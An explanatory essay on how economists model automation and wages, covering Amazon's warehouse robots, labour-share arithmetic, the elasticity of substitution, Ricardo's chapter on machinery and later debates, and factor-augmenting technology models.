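# Human labour versus machines: how economists frame automation and living standards

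## How economics describes people, machines and pay

Automation means machines taking over tasks that people used to do. Economists have argued for about two centuries over its effects on jobs, wages and living standards, and much of the argument depends on how they describe the relation between people and machines. An old and intuitive description treats the two as rivals for the same work, so that people lose whatever work machines take on. In other descriptions, machines help workers, take over part of a job and leave the rest, or eventually do everything. The choice of description matters because the same machine can raise pay under one and lower it under another.

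### A warehouse that buys robots

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Amazon plans to automate 75 per cent of the company's operations. According to heise online's summary of that report, *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*, Amazon could do without 160,000 extra US workers within two years and more than 600,000 by 2033, even while doubling the number of products it sells. This would save about 30 cents per item. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) puts the company's workforce at almost 1.2 million. A company spokesperson told the Times that the plans reflected the view of only one team.

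Amazon mostly plans to avoid hiring new workers, and Fortune (2025) pointed out in a later article that this differs from cutting existing staff. The loss would fall on future applicants, who may not know they have lost anything.

Some work gains value at the same time. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods and sort parcels, and Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, described human work shifting towards monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Amazon advertises a robotics apprenticeship with hourly wages up to 40 per cent above those of its entry-level roles, though this is the employer's stated maximum, not a typical raise. In IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), a senior manager at Tracy calls the long-run effect on jobs uncertain.

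Amazon could pass the 30 cents on to shoppers, in which case everyone's pay buys slightly more, keep them as profit for shareholders, or share them with the remaining staff. Part of the gain from automation also goes to the firms that make the robots. North American companies bought nearly 18,000 warehouse robots for about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to ITIF's *Robot Purchases in North American Warehousing Industry Totaled $1.2B* (2026). That is an average of roughly $67,000 per robot.

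### Inputs, output and the wage

In economics, a factor of production is anything that earns income by contributing to output. The usual factors are labour, land and capital. Capital includes machines, buildings, software and computing power. A production function gives the output a firm or country can get from each combination of factors.

Suppose a small sorting centre has ten workers and a fixed set of machines, and handles 1,000 parcels an hour. Each parcel brings in 50 cents after the centre has paid for fuel, packaging and other outside purchases. This remainder is called value added, and dollar figures for output below refer to it. An eleventh worker would raise the total to 1,060 parcels an hour. The increase is 60, less than the average of 100 per worker, because eleven people would share the same machines. Those 60 parcels are the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output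 from one more unit of labour with the other inputs unchanged.

The eleventh worker adds sixty parcels an hour, worth $30, so the centre gains by hiring that worker at any wage below $30 an hour. Its competitors gain too, and their bids for the same people push the wage towards $30. In competitive models, the marginal product of an input therefore sets its pay. An employer with few local rivals can pay less. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review that supplies much of the field's current vocabulary, leaves that possibility out of its main model.

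At $30 an hour the ten workers together earn $300 of the $500 that the centre produces. Their labour share, the fraction of total income paid to workers, is 60 per cent. The other $200 goes to whoever owns the machines, the building and the land. The labour share and the wage are connected by simple arithmetic:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

For the sorting centre, $30 = 0.60 × $50. No theory of wages stands behind this. It only restates that the wage bill divided by the number of workers equals the wage bill divided by output, times output divided by workers. But it disposes of a common mistake, which is to infer from a falling labour share that pay must be falling too. Let the centre buy robots, and let the labour share drop to 50 per cent:

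| | Output per worker-hour | Labour share | Average hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | $50 | 60% | $30.00 |
| Robots that add a lot | $75 | 50% | $37.50 |
| Robots that add a little | $55 | 50% | $27.50 |

Workers get a smaller share of output in both of the lower rows. In this example, they earn more only if the robots raise output per worker-hour by more than a fifth, to above $60.

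The real wage, meaning what an hour's pay can buy, is what matters to workers. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming paid 4.5 per cent more in wages and benefits per hour worked. Higher consumer prices offset most of that increase, and real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. The labour share stood at 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The United States has therefore recently had both a record-low labour share and rising real pay, though the rise is small and sensitive to timing. The August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) showed real hourly pay falling by 0.1 per cent over the year to the second quarter.

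Applying the arithmetic to real data requires care with prices. For the whole business sector, the quarterly changes in FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a data series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compound to a fall in the labour share of about 1.6 per cent (not percentage points) over the same year. Together with a 2.1 per cent rise in output per hour, this implies that pay rose by about 0.5 per cent, but the Bureau's figure for that sector is 0.9 per cent. The formula gives a lower figure because it adjusts pay for the prices of what businesses produce, which rose faster that year than the consumer prices the Bureau uses.

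The level of the labour share also depends on how it is measured. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a fraction of gross domestic income. The Bureau's measure covers only businesses and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labour, so it makes sense to compare each series only with its own past. The long decline is clear, however. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr put the share at between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001.

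None of these national figures isolates the effect of automation. Restrepo cites more direct evidence from a study of European industries by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels. They estimated that going from no robots to the density found in car making roughly doubles or more than doubles value added per worker, and raises average wages by about 10 per cent. If output per worker doubles while wages rise by a tenth, the labour share falls by nearly half.

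### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes to the extent that a firm can use one in place of the other, and complements to the extent that it needs both. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures this. If the price of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to the wage, firms raise the ratio of machines to labour by σ per cent.

Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, and gross complements when it is below 1. If a canteen serves rice or potatoes and rice becomes slightly cheaper, the cook can change the menu a good deal, so σ is probably well above 1. If vans become cheaper, a courier firm still has little reason to own two per driver, so σ is close to 0.

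When machines become cheaper, the labour share falls if σ is above 1 and rises if it is below 1, because σ determines how spending on machines changes relative to wages. Suppose machines become 1 per cent cheaper. With σ = 2, firms use 2 per cent more machines per worker, so their spending on machines rises by about 1 per cent relative to wages, and the labour share falls. With σ = 0.5, they use only half a per cent more, so spending on machines falls relative to wages, and the labour share rises. With σ = 1, the shares do not change. These results assume that technology is constant, and they do not show whether the wage itself rises or falls.

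A robot that sorts parcels as well as a person does is a perfect substitute for that person in sorting, but that doesn't mean robots and people are substitutes across the warehouse, let alone across the economy. The site manager of Amazon's centre in Wilmington, Delaware, explains in WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* that a robot brings containers of packages to the dock door and a person then loads the truck, so a parcel has to go through both steps.

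Some invented numbers make the point. Say one person can either sort or load 100 parcels an hour, and every parcel needs both. Ten people, five on each step, ship 500 parcels. Now robots take over all the sorting. The ten people move to loading and ship 1,000. An extra worker used to add 50 parcels an hour, splitting the time between the two steps, and now adds 100. An extra robot adds nothing once the robots can keep up with the loaders. People and robots are perfect substitutes in one task and strict complements in the warehouse as a whole. (If customers want only 500 parcels, five loaders are enough and the other five people have to look for work elsewhere, so the happy result depends on demand as well as on the technology.)

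Restrepo builds this distinction into his model. Within a task, labour and capital add up, so a welding robot can replace a human welder. But a car also needs design, purchasing and assembly, and a separate elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The σ between capital and labour for a whole firm or industry combines the ease of swapping tasks with the ease of swapping people for machines inside the tasks where the choice is close. It can be below 1 even though every robot perfectly replaces a worker at its task. Restrepo cites estimates by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that put it below 1.

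### Jobs, wages, shares and living standards

Public argument about automation often runs together four outcomes that can move in different directions: employment, wages, the labour share and living standards.

Average pay in American factories can rise even as employment and the labour share fall. Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated what happens when an industry goes from no robots to ten per thousand workers, the level in metalworking. Restrepo reports that value added rises by 12.5 per cent, employment falls by 6.25 per cent and the labour share drops by 5 percentage points. Output per worker is then 20 per cent higher. If the industry began with a labour share of 60 per cent (an assumption, chosen to match the sorting centre), average pay per worker would be 10 per cent higher.

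That average covers only people who still work in the industry, so it can rise when lower-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. These estimates also compare industries that adopted robots with industries that did not, so they do not measure the effect on the whole country, where displaced workers may find other jobs and cheaper goods may raise spending elsewhere.

Living standards are what people can consume out of all their income, including wages, returns on property, and transfers such as pensions and benefits. If a household's wages fall from $300 to $275 a week while its income from shares rises from $20 to $60, its living standard rises, provided prices don't change. A neighbour with the same job and no shares is $25 a week worse off. Which of the two households is typical depends on who owns the capital and on what governments tax and pay out, not on the production function.

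Leisure and working conditions should be measured separately, since income does not capture them. Issue Number One's *Warehouse automation is costly solution to labor shortages* (2026), from the journalism school of the City University of New York, cites research on Amazon's automated centres that found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more of the less serious ones, such as strains and sprains. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a severe injury is, and neither wages nor the labour share would reflect the change.

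### What a framing is

In everyday speech, framing means choice of words, which does not change the thing described. Fox and Shorey (2025) object to this kind of framing in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, noting that Amazon presents its plans as collaboration and that its internal documents avoid the terms "automation" and "AI".

Economists who model automation choose the units of analysis (factors, tasks or owners) and what technology may do to them. A sorting robot can enter a model as additional capital, as a machine that takes over sorting from people, or as a source of income for its owner. In a model with only two factors and a production function of fixed shape, new technology can make capital more plentiful or more productive, but it cannot take a particular job away from a particular group of workers. Restrepo criticises such models for missing this. The different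 framings lead to different predictions for wages, employment and the labour share, so economists can check them against data.

In the contest framing, labour and machines are rivals for the same work, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In models of factor-augmenting technology, an invention has the same effect as giving the economy more labour or more capital in all of that input's uses. Task models divide production into units of work that firms assign to people or machines, and automation moves some of those units from people to machines. In models with weak links, tasks are gross complements, and the scarcest one limits total output. Proposals to augment people rather than replace them treat the kind of AI that gets built as a choice. Models of artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that machines can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, so who can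 consume what depends largely on who owns the machines.

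## Labour against machinery, from Ricardo to Leontief

David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, wrote the best-known early defence of the contest framing. He had first argued the opposite, telling the House of Commons in 1819, the year he entered Parliament, that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). He reversed his position in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now wrote that workers' opinion that machines often harmed them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

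### The opinion Ricardo gave up

Ricardo had believed that a labour-saving machine benefits everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people change jobs. The first owner of the machine makes large profits until competitors copy it and the price of the product falls to its new, lower cost. Landlords and capitalists can then buy more with the same money, and so can workers, provided their money wages don't fall.

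Ricardo thought wages would not fall because the capital that used to pay the displaced workers still existed, and its owner would want to use it. Suppose better machinery lets the same number of people make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Half the stocking-makers are then surplus. Their employer can use the same capital to hire them to make something else, and people will buy it because, as Adam Smith had observed, they can eat only so much but have no clear limit to their desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts.

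Much of this is still the standard optimistic answer. It depends on the assumption that capital once used to pay wages will continue to be used that way, which Ricardo came to doubt.

### Half the men build a machine

The chapter's example is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. His capital of £20,000 consists of £7,000 in fixed capital (buildings and tools) and £13,000 in circulating capital, the food and other necessities that support the workers until the next year's output is ready. He makes a profit of 10 per cent, or £2,000 a year.

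In Ricardo's example, a capitalist pays £13,000 in wages in an ordinary year, and the workers spend it on the food and necessities he sells. By the end of the year they have produced another £15,000 worth. He consumes £2,000 of that and has £13,000 left to start the next year. Ricardo calls the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

One year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine, still paying out £13,000 in wages. The other half produce £7,500 of goods, half the usual amount, and the machine is also worth £7,500. The capitalist is no poorer, because his old fixed capital, the machine and the goods add up to £22,000, which is his usual capital plus his usual profit. But after he consumes his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 of goods left to pay wages, because the rest of the old wage fund has gone into the machine.

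| | Ordinary year | Building year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of the machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The fund for wages falls by 58 per cent and stays there. With the machine, the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year after the cost of repairs, enough to replace their own wages and yield the £2,000 profit. The capitalist has no reason to mind that gross produce has halved. Ricardo explained that he had been wrong to suppose that when a society's net income rises, its gross income must rise too.

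The workers who keep their jobs are more productive, with output per pound of wages rising from about £1.15 to £1.36. The labour share falls from 87 to 73 per cent. If pay per worker doesn't change, all the harm comes from lost jobs, although in practice people looking for work would probably also bid wages down.

Ricardo's example does not explain why a capitalist would install the machine for the same £2,000. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out a set of unstated assumptions under which his numbers are consistent. They assume that the economy is not growing, the original fixed capital never wears out, and the machine is useful on good land but not on the worst land in cultivation. The capitalist installs it in the hope of extra profit, but landlords then capture the gain through higher rents. If the landlords spent that gain on luxuries made entirely by hand,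 this would create new jobs, but it would replace all the lost ones only if rents rose from £1,100 to at least £9,350 a year.

Meacci (2008), in *The Machinery Question*, points out that the machine need not be any better than existing machines for Ricardo's result to hold. The result follows so long as the capitalist builds it without saving more out of his profit, because workers lose when labour moves from producing food to producing equipment. The £20,000 example therefore fits awkwardly with the idea of a contest between labour and machines, since building the machine harms workers by using up the wage fund before the machine has taken over any work.

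### Horses in place of men

Ricardo's other case is closer to direct competition between workers and what replaces them. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them could instead support horses, which would bring in more produce even after interest on the cost of buying them, so the switch is profitable. Here total output can rise while the demand for labour falls, so the case does not depend on output halving, which made the first example so strange.

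In 1830, the economist Nassau Senior gave a version with numbers in one of his *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*. Twenty farm workers grow enough to feed themselves and six others, who make things for the farmer. Five horses can do the work of ten men and eat as much as eight. With the horses and ten men, the farm grows as much as before. After the horses and farm workers have eaten, enough remains to feed eight people working for the farmer's own benefit, instead of six. The farmer is better off, but the farm now supports eighteen people instead of twenty-six. Horses, unlike looms, eat food that could have fed the labourers they replace.

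Ricardo's statement that machinery and labour are "in constant competition" comes near the end of the chapter, where he explains when employers buy machines. As population grows, food becomes harder to produce, wages rise to cover its cost, and machines that were too expensive become worth buying. He thought employers in America, where food was cheap, were much less tempted to use them. As Meacci notes, this passage is about the causes of mechanisation, not its effects. Ricardo also predicted that demand for labour would keep growing as capital grew, but less and less in proportion to it.

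Ricardo set labour against machinery most starkly in a letter of 30 June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. If machinery could do everything that labour did, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labour", and only capitalists able to buy or hire a machine would be entitled to consume anything.

### Ricardo's own limits, and McCulloch's protest

Ricardo did not want readers to conclude that machinery should be discouraged. He had imagined a sudden invention that everyone adopts at once, but real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, so employers need not draw on the existing wage fund. Cheaper goods also make it easier for capitalists to save out of the same income, and he expected these yearly savings soon to exceed what workers had lost to the machine. Finally, a country that kept machines out would drive its capital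 abroad. This would be worse for its workers, because machines at home only slow the growth of demand for labour, while capital that leaves the country employs nobody there.

These are large concessions. Freni and Salvadori agree that in a growing economy the harm would be limited to a temporary slowdown and some passing unemployment. But if an initially stationary economy adopts machinery gradually, they expect employment to settle below its starting level, though above the level in Ricardo's example. Ricardo did not say how long he meant by "soon".

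His follower J. R. McCulloch, an economist in Edinburgh, thought the chapter was a disaster. He had just published what economists now call the compensation theory, and *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) traces its development. Suppose the same quantity of cotton goods can now be made with a tenth of the labour, and the price of the goods falls by nine-tenths. McCulloch argued that sales would grow enough to keep the other nine-tenths of the workers employed. Even if sales did not grow, customers would have money left over, and the trades in which they spent it would take on the displaced workers. A year earlier he had accepted that putting more capital into machines lowers wages at first, and he expected the recovery to come later and indirectly.

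In a letter of 5 June 1821 McCulloch complained that Ricardo's public recantation would discredit economics. He thought the only question that mattered was whether machines make goods cheaper. If they do, every class gains, and if they don't, nobody will build them. If Ricardo's reasoning was sound, he added, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". (The Luddites were workers who broke machines in the 1810s.)

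Ricardo answered with a second example, which deserves to be better known than the first because it gives the manufacturer a good reason to adopt the machine. A clothier produces 10,000 yards at £2 a yard. His labour costs equal the value of 9,000 yards, leaving a profit of 1,000 yards, or £2,000. With a machine and the same total capital, he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. The price falls to £1 10s, and his profit rises to £2,250. Cloth is cheaper and the clothier is richer, but output has fallen by 70 per cent and the workers receive far less of it. Ricardo granted that cheaper goods benefit people as buyers, but he worried that there would be fewer buyers.

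McCulloch replied that cloth could not become scarcer without its price rising. Ricardo conceded that the price might rise for a while, until more capital moved into the trade, and asked what would happen to the workers in the meantime. By then the two men agreed on more than they admitted, and much of their remaining disagreement was factual, over whether machines reduced total output.

### Senior looks at the cotton trade

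Senior accepted Ricardo's logic and, like Meacci much later, attributed the harm to workers to the expense of building the machine. Workers would gain if the capitalist paid for it out of profits, or if it produced enough. But Senior did not believe there was a single recorded case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's annual output. Production of cotton cloth for the British market had risen from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, after the power loom came into use.

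Senior did take the horses seriously, and said such cases were occurring in Ireland. A tract of 500 acres on which fifty families grew their own food might become a single farm, where ten families and ten horses produced enough food for thirty. He expected the eventual results to be good but acknowledged that the change itself generally brought distress.

His cotton figures are strong evidence against the £20,000 example, in which output halves, but they don't show what happened to the people who wove the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weekly pay of handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home, fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Their real pay more than halved. Cotton factory workers' pay rose from 121 pence to 124 over the same period, but prices rose faster, so their real pay fell by about 10 per cent. An industry's output can therefore grow quickly while its workers'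 pay falls, as in Ricardo's example of the horses.

It is less clear how much of the weavers' fall was due to machines. In 1820 Britain had about 14,150 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, up from 184,000 weavers in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so crowding probably explains part of the early decline, with power looms contributing more as they spread in the 1820s. Machines had also created the weavers' earlier prosperity, because when only spinning was mechanised, cheap yarn made weavers scarce and well paid.

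### Wicksell's objection and Samuelson's proof

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell agreed with Ricardo that a labour-saving invention can lower wages, but denied that it can lower total output. If displaced workers accept lower pay, older, labour-intensive methods become profitable again, and employers who use them hire the workers back. Everyone ends up working, and the country produces at least as much as before. Wicksell submitted a manuscript on the question to the *Economic Journal*, but John Maynard Keynes rejected it. Ricardo had made much the same argument to McCulloch in March 1820, before he changed his mind about machinery. He reasoned that if one employer's steam engine pushed wages down, other employers would no longer have a reason to buy one.

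In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), the American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo by proving that an invention can reduce both wages and output even when every market clears, so everyone who wants work at the going wage can find it. The proof depends on Ricardo's assumption that the supply of labour adjusts to keep wages at subsistence, the level at which the working population just maintains itself. If wages fall below that level, the population shrinks, workers become scarcer, and wages recover.

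The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let subsistence be one unit of food per worker, and let everything that workers do not receive go to owners as rent and interest:

| | Workers | Wage | Total wages | Owners' income | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| With robots, same population | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| With robots, after population adjusts | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 29 | 89 |

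The middle row shows Wicksell's result, in which wages fall but output rises. If people cannot live on a wage of 0.8, that outcome cannot last. In the bottom row, the sixty remaining workers all have jobs at the old wage and owners earn more than they did originally, but output is about a quarter lower because forty workers are gone. Wicksell had believed that an efficient economy rules out such a fall in output. Yet the bottom row may well be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, since sixty workers cannot produce what a hundred did.

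The subsistence assumption, that a fall in pay shrinks the workforce until wages recover, describes today's rich countries poorly. Without it, the argument that total output must fall fails. The conclusion that wages fall still holds, and Wicksell never disputed it. For present purposes, his row is the more worrying of the two because it does not depend on a shrinking population.

Historians of economics still disagree over what Ricardo meant. Hansson (1983), in *Wicksell's Critique of Ricardo's Chapter "On Machinery"*, sees Wicksell's objection as reflecting the difference between classical and neoclassical methods. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) calls Samuelson's interpretation of the chapter "highly questionable", arguing that classical economists allowed for unemployment even in normal competitive conditions. On that reading, Ricardo's redundant workers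 may stay unemployed, and Samuelson did not need to remove them from the population.

### Leontief's horses

In Ricardo's case, horses replaced men. Cars and tractors later replaced the horses, and around 1980 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief feared that computers and robots would eventually replace people too. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, calls Leontief's claim one of the most provocative in economic thought and notes that few economists agreed with it at the time.

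Once the extra output from a working horse is worth less than its feed and stabling, its owner has no reason to keep it, however strong it is, and its feed cannot be cut to make up the difference. In a competitive market a person's wage also depends on marginal product, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the wage will exceed the cost of living. If machines could do all of someone's work for less than that person needs to live on, the labour market alone would protect them no better than it protected the horse. Horses fit Samuelson's assumption better than people do, since breeders can raise fewer of them as soon as they become unprofitable.

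But horses did only a few kinds of work, mostly pulling and carrying, and had no other work to move to when engines did those things better. People can do many other kinds of work. How much this protects them depends on how many of those kinds machines can also do cheaply. Susskind thinks economists should now take the spirit of Leontief's fear more seriously, though not always the substance. He observes that recent models no longer set a fixed limit on what machines can do, but commonly still assume that any new kind of work will suit people better than machines.

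People also differ from the horses that tractors replaced because many own shares, houses or pensions, though this is little help to a household that lives entirely on wages.

Unlike horses, people in a democracy can vote to tax the owners of machines, pay for retraining or limit how employers use machines. The handloom weavers had little of this power. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Wider voting rights might have changed who bore the losses from the decline of the weavers' trade, even if they had not saved it.

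### Why the framing lasted

The framing has lasted partly because of well-documented political conflict. English workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779. Cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that small hand-operated machines belonged to the poor while the patent machines generally belonged to the rich. They objected to the owners as much as to the machines. Resistance to spinning machinery then died down because a growing trade soon re-employed those who lost work. Weavers were less fortunate, and their protests peaked in 1818–19. In August 1819 the authorities in Manchester forcibly broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people for parliamentary reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

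McCulloch warned Ricardo that opponents of machinery would "fortify themselves by your authority". Ishii notes that neoclassical economists later attacked Ricardo's chapter on machinery, while Marxists praised it as a foundation for Karl Marx's theory of surplus population.

The weavers' troubles may have changed Ricardo's mind, but this is only an inference. Acemoglu and Johnson consider it likely. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, and from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee that heard extensive evidence about poverty. Acemoglu and Johnson also concede that nobody has identified a specific moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo credited "further reflection", and his chapter does not mention the weavers. The simpler account has nevertheless become part of the present debate. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) says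 that he changed his mind after seeing the collapse of weavers' pay at first hand.

Economists of the time also divided people into classes. *Economics and Ideology*, an essay on Ricardo's successors, quotes his preface, in which he called the laws that divide output between rent, profit and wages "the principal problem in Political Economy". Senior, in *Political Economy*, likewise divided output among landlords, capitalists and labourers. This scheme, in which a worker with savings is hard to place, may have encouraged economists to see machines as belonging to the side opposed to workers, though this is only a guess.

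Later models with two factors, labour and capital, retained part of this conflict, because a larger share of income for one is by definition a smaller share for the other. But Susskind argues that these models, which could not show machines taking work away from people, encouraged economists to be optimistic about wages.

Senior explained popular fears of machinery psychologically. In Birmingham he had seen a small screw that let one man cut as many corkscrew shanks as sixty could before. He reasoned that some corkscrew-makers must have lost their jobs, while everyone who bought a corkscrew saved a little money. He thought people dwell on "the evil that is concentrated" and overlook "the benefit that is diffused". This is plausible, and Amazon's plans show a similar imbalance between 600,000 jobs and a saving of 30 cents an item. But Senior offered no evidence about how people form their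 opinions, and a corkscrew-maker who feared for his job was not necessarily mistaken.

Economists can treat labour and machinery as competitors and still conclude that workers gain. McCulloch and Senior asked whether machinery harms workers as a class and concluded that, with rare exceptions, they benefit. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning took up a modern version of the question in "Robot Arithmetic", whose abstract appears in Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. They say the data support that condition. The average wage can still rise while pay in a particular trade, such as handloom weaving, collapses.

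## Technology as help to labour or to capital

For most of the twentieth century, economists' standard models contained no machines that take over somebody's work. Output came from two inputs, capital and labour, and new technology made one or both of them more productive:

Y = F(BK, AL)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and F is the production function. B measures how productive capital is, and A measures how productive labour is. If A doubles, ten workers count for as much as twenty did before, in everything they do. Economists call a rise in A labour-augmenting technology and a rise in B capital-augmenting technology. Susskind traces the first idea to Roy Harrod in 1942 and the second to Robert Solow in 1956. In 1932, John Hicks had considered technology that raises both A and B.

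### Why economists liked the model

Economists can estimate A and B from the national accounts, without the impossible task of working out how every invention since 1950 affected production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, did so for American private business and found that A grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, a more than fivefold increase.

The model also explains why pay rose with mechanisation. A farm worker adds more to the harvest with a tractor than with a spade, so farmers who compete for workers will pay more for one who drives a tractor.

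This approach is best known for its success in explaining long-run growth. For much of the twentieth century, output per worker in the rich countries grew fairly steadily while labour and capital kept roughly constant shares of income. *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Jones and Scrimgeour, 2004) gives a clear proof, of a result economists usually credit to Hirofumi Uzawa, that this pattern can occur in a standard growth model only if technology acts as a rise in A, the term that multiplies labour.

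On a steady path, capital grows as fast as output and its share of income stays the same, so each unit of capital earns a constant return. But capital also grows faster than the number of workers, and more machines per worker would normally lower the return. The return stays constant only if technology increases the effective labour each worker supplies as fast as output per worker grows. Wages then grow at that rate too.

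The theorem doesn't explain why inventors produced this particular kind of progress. Jones and Scrimgeour note that economists of the 1960s worked on the question without reaching a clear answer. The question doesn't arise if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is exactly 1, because any rise in B is then equivalent to some rise in A.

### What happens to the wage

In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) derive how each kind of technology affects pay. They assume competitive markets, fixed amounts of capital and labour, and constant returns to scale, which means doubling both inputs doubles output.

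Let s be capital's share of income, and suppose B rises by 1 per cent. Firms now have 1 per cent more effective capital (BK) and the same labour, so output rises by s per cent. Write p for the percentage change in what a unit of effective capital earns, and w for the percentage change in the wage. Under constant returns, payments to capital and labour add up to the whole of output. Capital's income grows by 1 + p per cent and labour's by w per cent, so

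s(1 + p) + (1 − s)w = s, which simplifies to sp + (1 − s)w = 0.

The second equation comes from the definition of σ. Firms will use 1 per cent more effective capital per worker only if its price falls by 1/σ per cent relative to the wage:

w − p = 1/σ.

Together these give w = s/σ. Both s and σ are positive, so better capital always raises the wage in this model. Because K and B enter only as a product, buying 1 per cent more machines of the same kind raises the wage as much as making the existing ones 1 per cent better.

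When A rises by 1 per cent, effective labour becomes more plentiful, and by the same algebra the pay for each effective unit falls by s/σ per cent. But each worker supplies 1 per cent more of those units, so the wage changes by 1 − s/σ per cent. It falls only if σ is below s.

With a capital share of 0.4, as in the parcel-sorting centre, a 1 per cent improvement has these effects, in per cent:

| σ | Wage, better capital | Labour share, better capital | Wage, better labour | Labour share, better labour |
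|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | +1.33 | +0.93 | −0.33 | −0.93 |

A change of −0.40 per cent lowers a labour share of 60 per cent to 59.76 per cent. Better capital lowers the labour share only when σ is above 1, and better labour lowers it only when σ is below 1.

Making workers more productive can cut their pay. A courier firm with ten vans and ten drivers might adopt a remote-control system that lets one driver run two vans at once. Five drivers could then run the whole fleet. All ten would compete for that work, so their pay would fall even though each could do twice as much as before, and the gain would go to the vans' owner. In the bottom row of the table, a 1 per cent rise in A raises the return on capital by 2 per cent and lowers the wage by a third of 1 per cent.

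The drivers lose only while vans are scarce. If the firm buys ten more, all the drivers are busy again, each with two vans. In general, if capital grows by the same percentage as A, the wage does too, whatever σ is. A low σ is therefore compatible with two centuries of rising pay.

### How low is σ?

Acemoglu and Restrepo called the values needed for a fall in wages "unrealistic", because most of the estimates they knew of put σ between 0.5 and 1, above the capital share of 0.3 to 0.4. That judgement looks less safe after Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias (some results being more likely to be published than others), for studies that relied on comparisons between countries, and for studies that ignored how firms choose their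 capital.

Other recent estimates of σ are a little higher. Jones and Tonetti cite a range of 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. They put the average capital share in American private business since 1950 at 0.35. At that share, pay falls by 0.17 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A if σ is 0.3, and rises slightly if σ is in Young's range. The threshold, which is the capital share, has probably risen as well. About 47 per cent of the income of American businesses outside farming now goes to something other than labour, though some of that is profit from market power rather than a return on machines. On current evidence, better labour could lower pay while capital stays fixed.

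The model has more trouble explaining the labour share. If σ is below 1, as most of these estimates suggest, better machines should have raised labour's share of income, and in the United States it has fallen. More productive labour would lower the share, but Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *A task-based approach to inequality* that this effect is far too weak. With σ at 0.8 and a labour share of 60 per cent, a 1 per cent rise in A lowers an industry's labour share by only 0.08 per cent at given wages and capital costs. Labour would have to become more than three times as productive to cut the share from 60 to 54 per cent. They calculate that productivity would have had to grow several times faster than it did to explain the actual changes this way.

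This argument depends on σ being fairly close to 1. If σ were 0.3, A would need to rise by only about 40 per cent to produce the same fall in the labour share, which is large but not absurd over a few decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the higher figure because they need an elasticity for whole industries, where customers can also switch between firms that use more and less labour. This makes σ larger than it is inside any one firm.

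### More graduates, better paid

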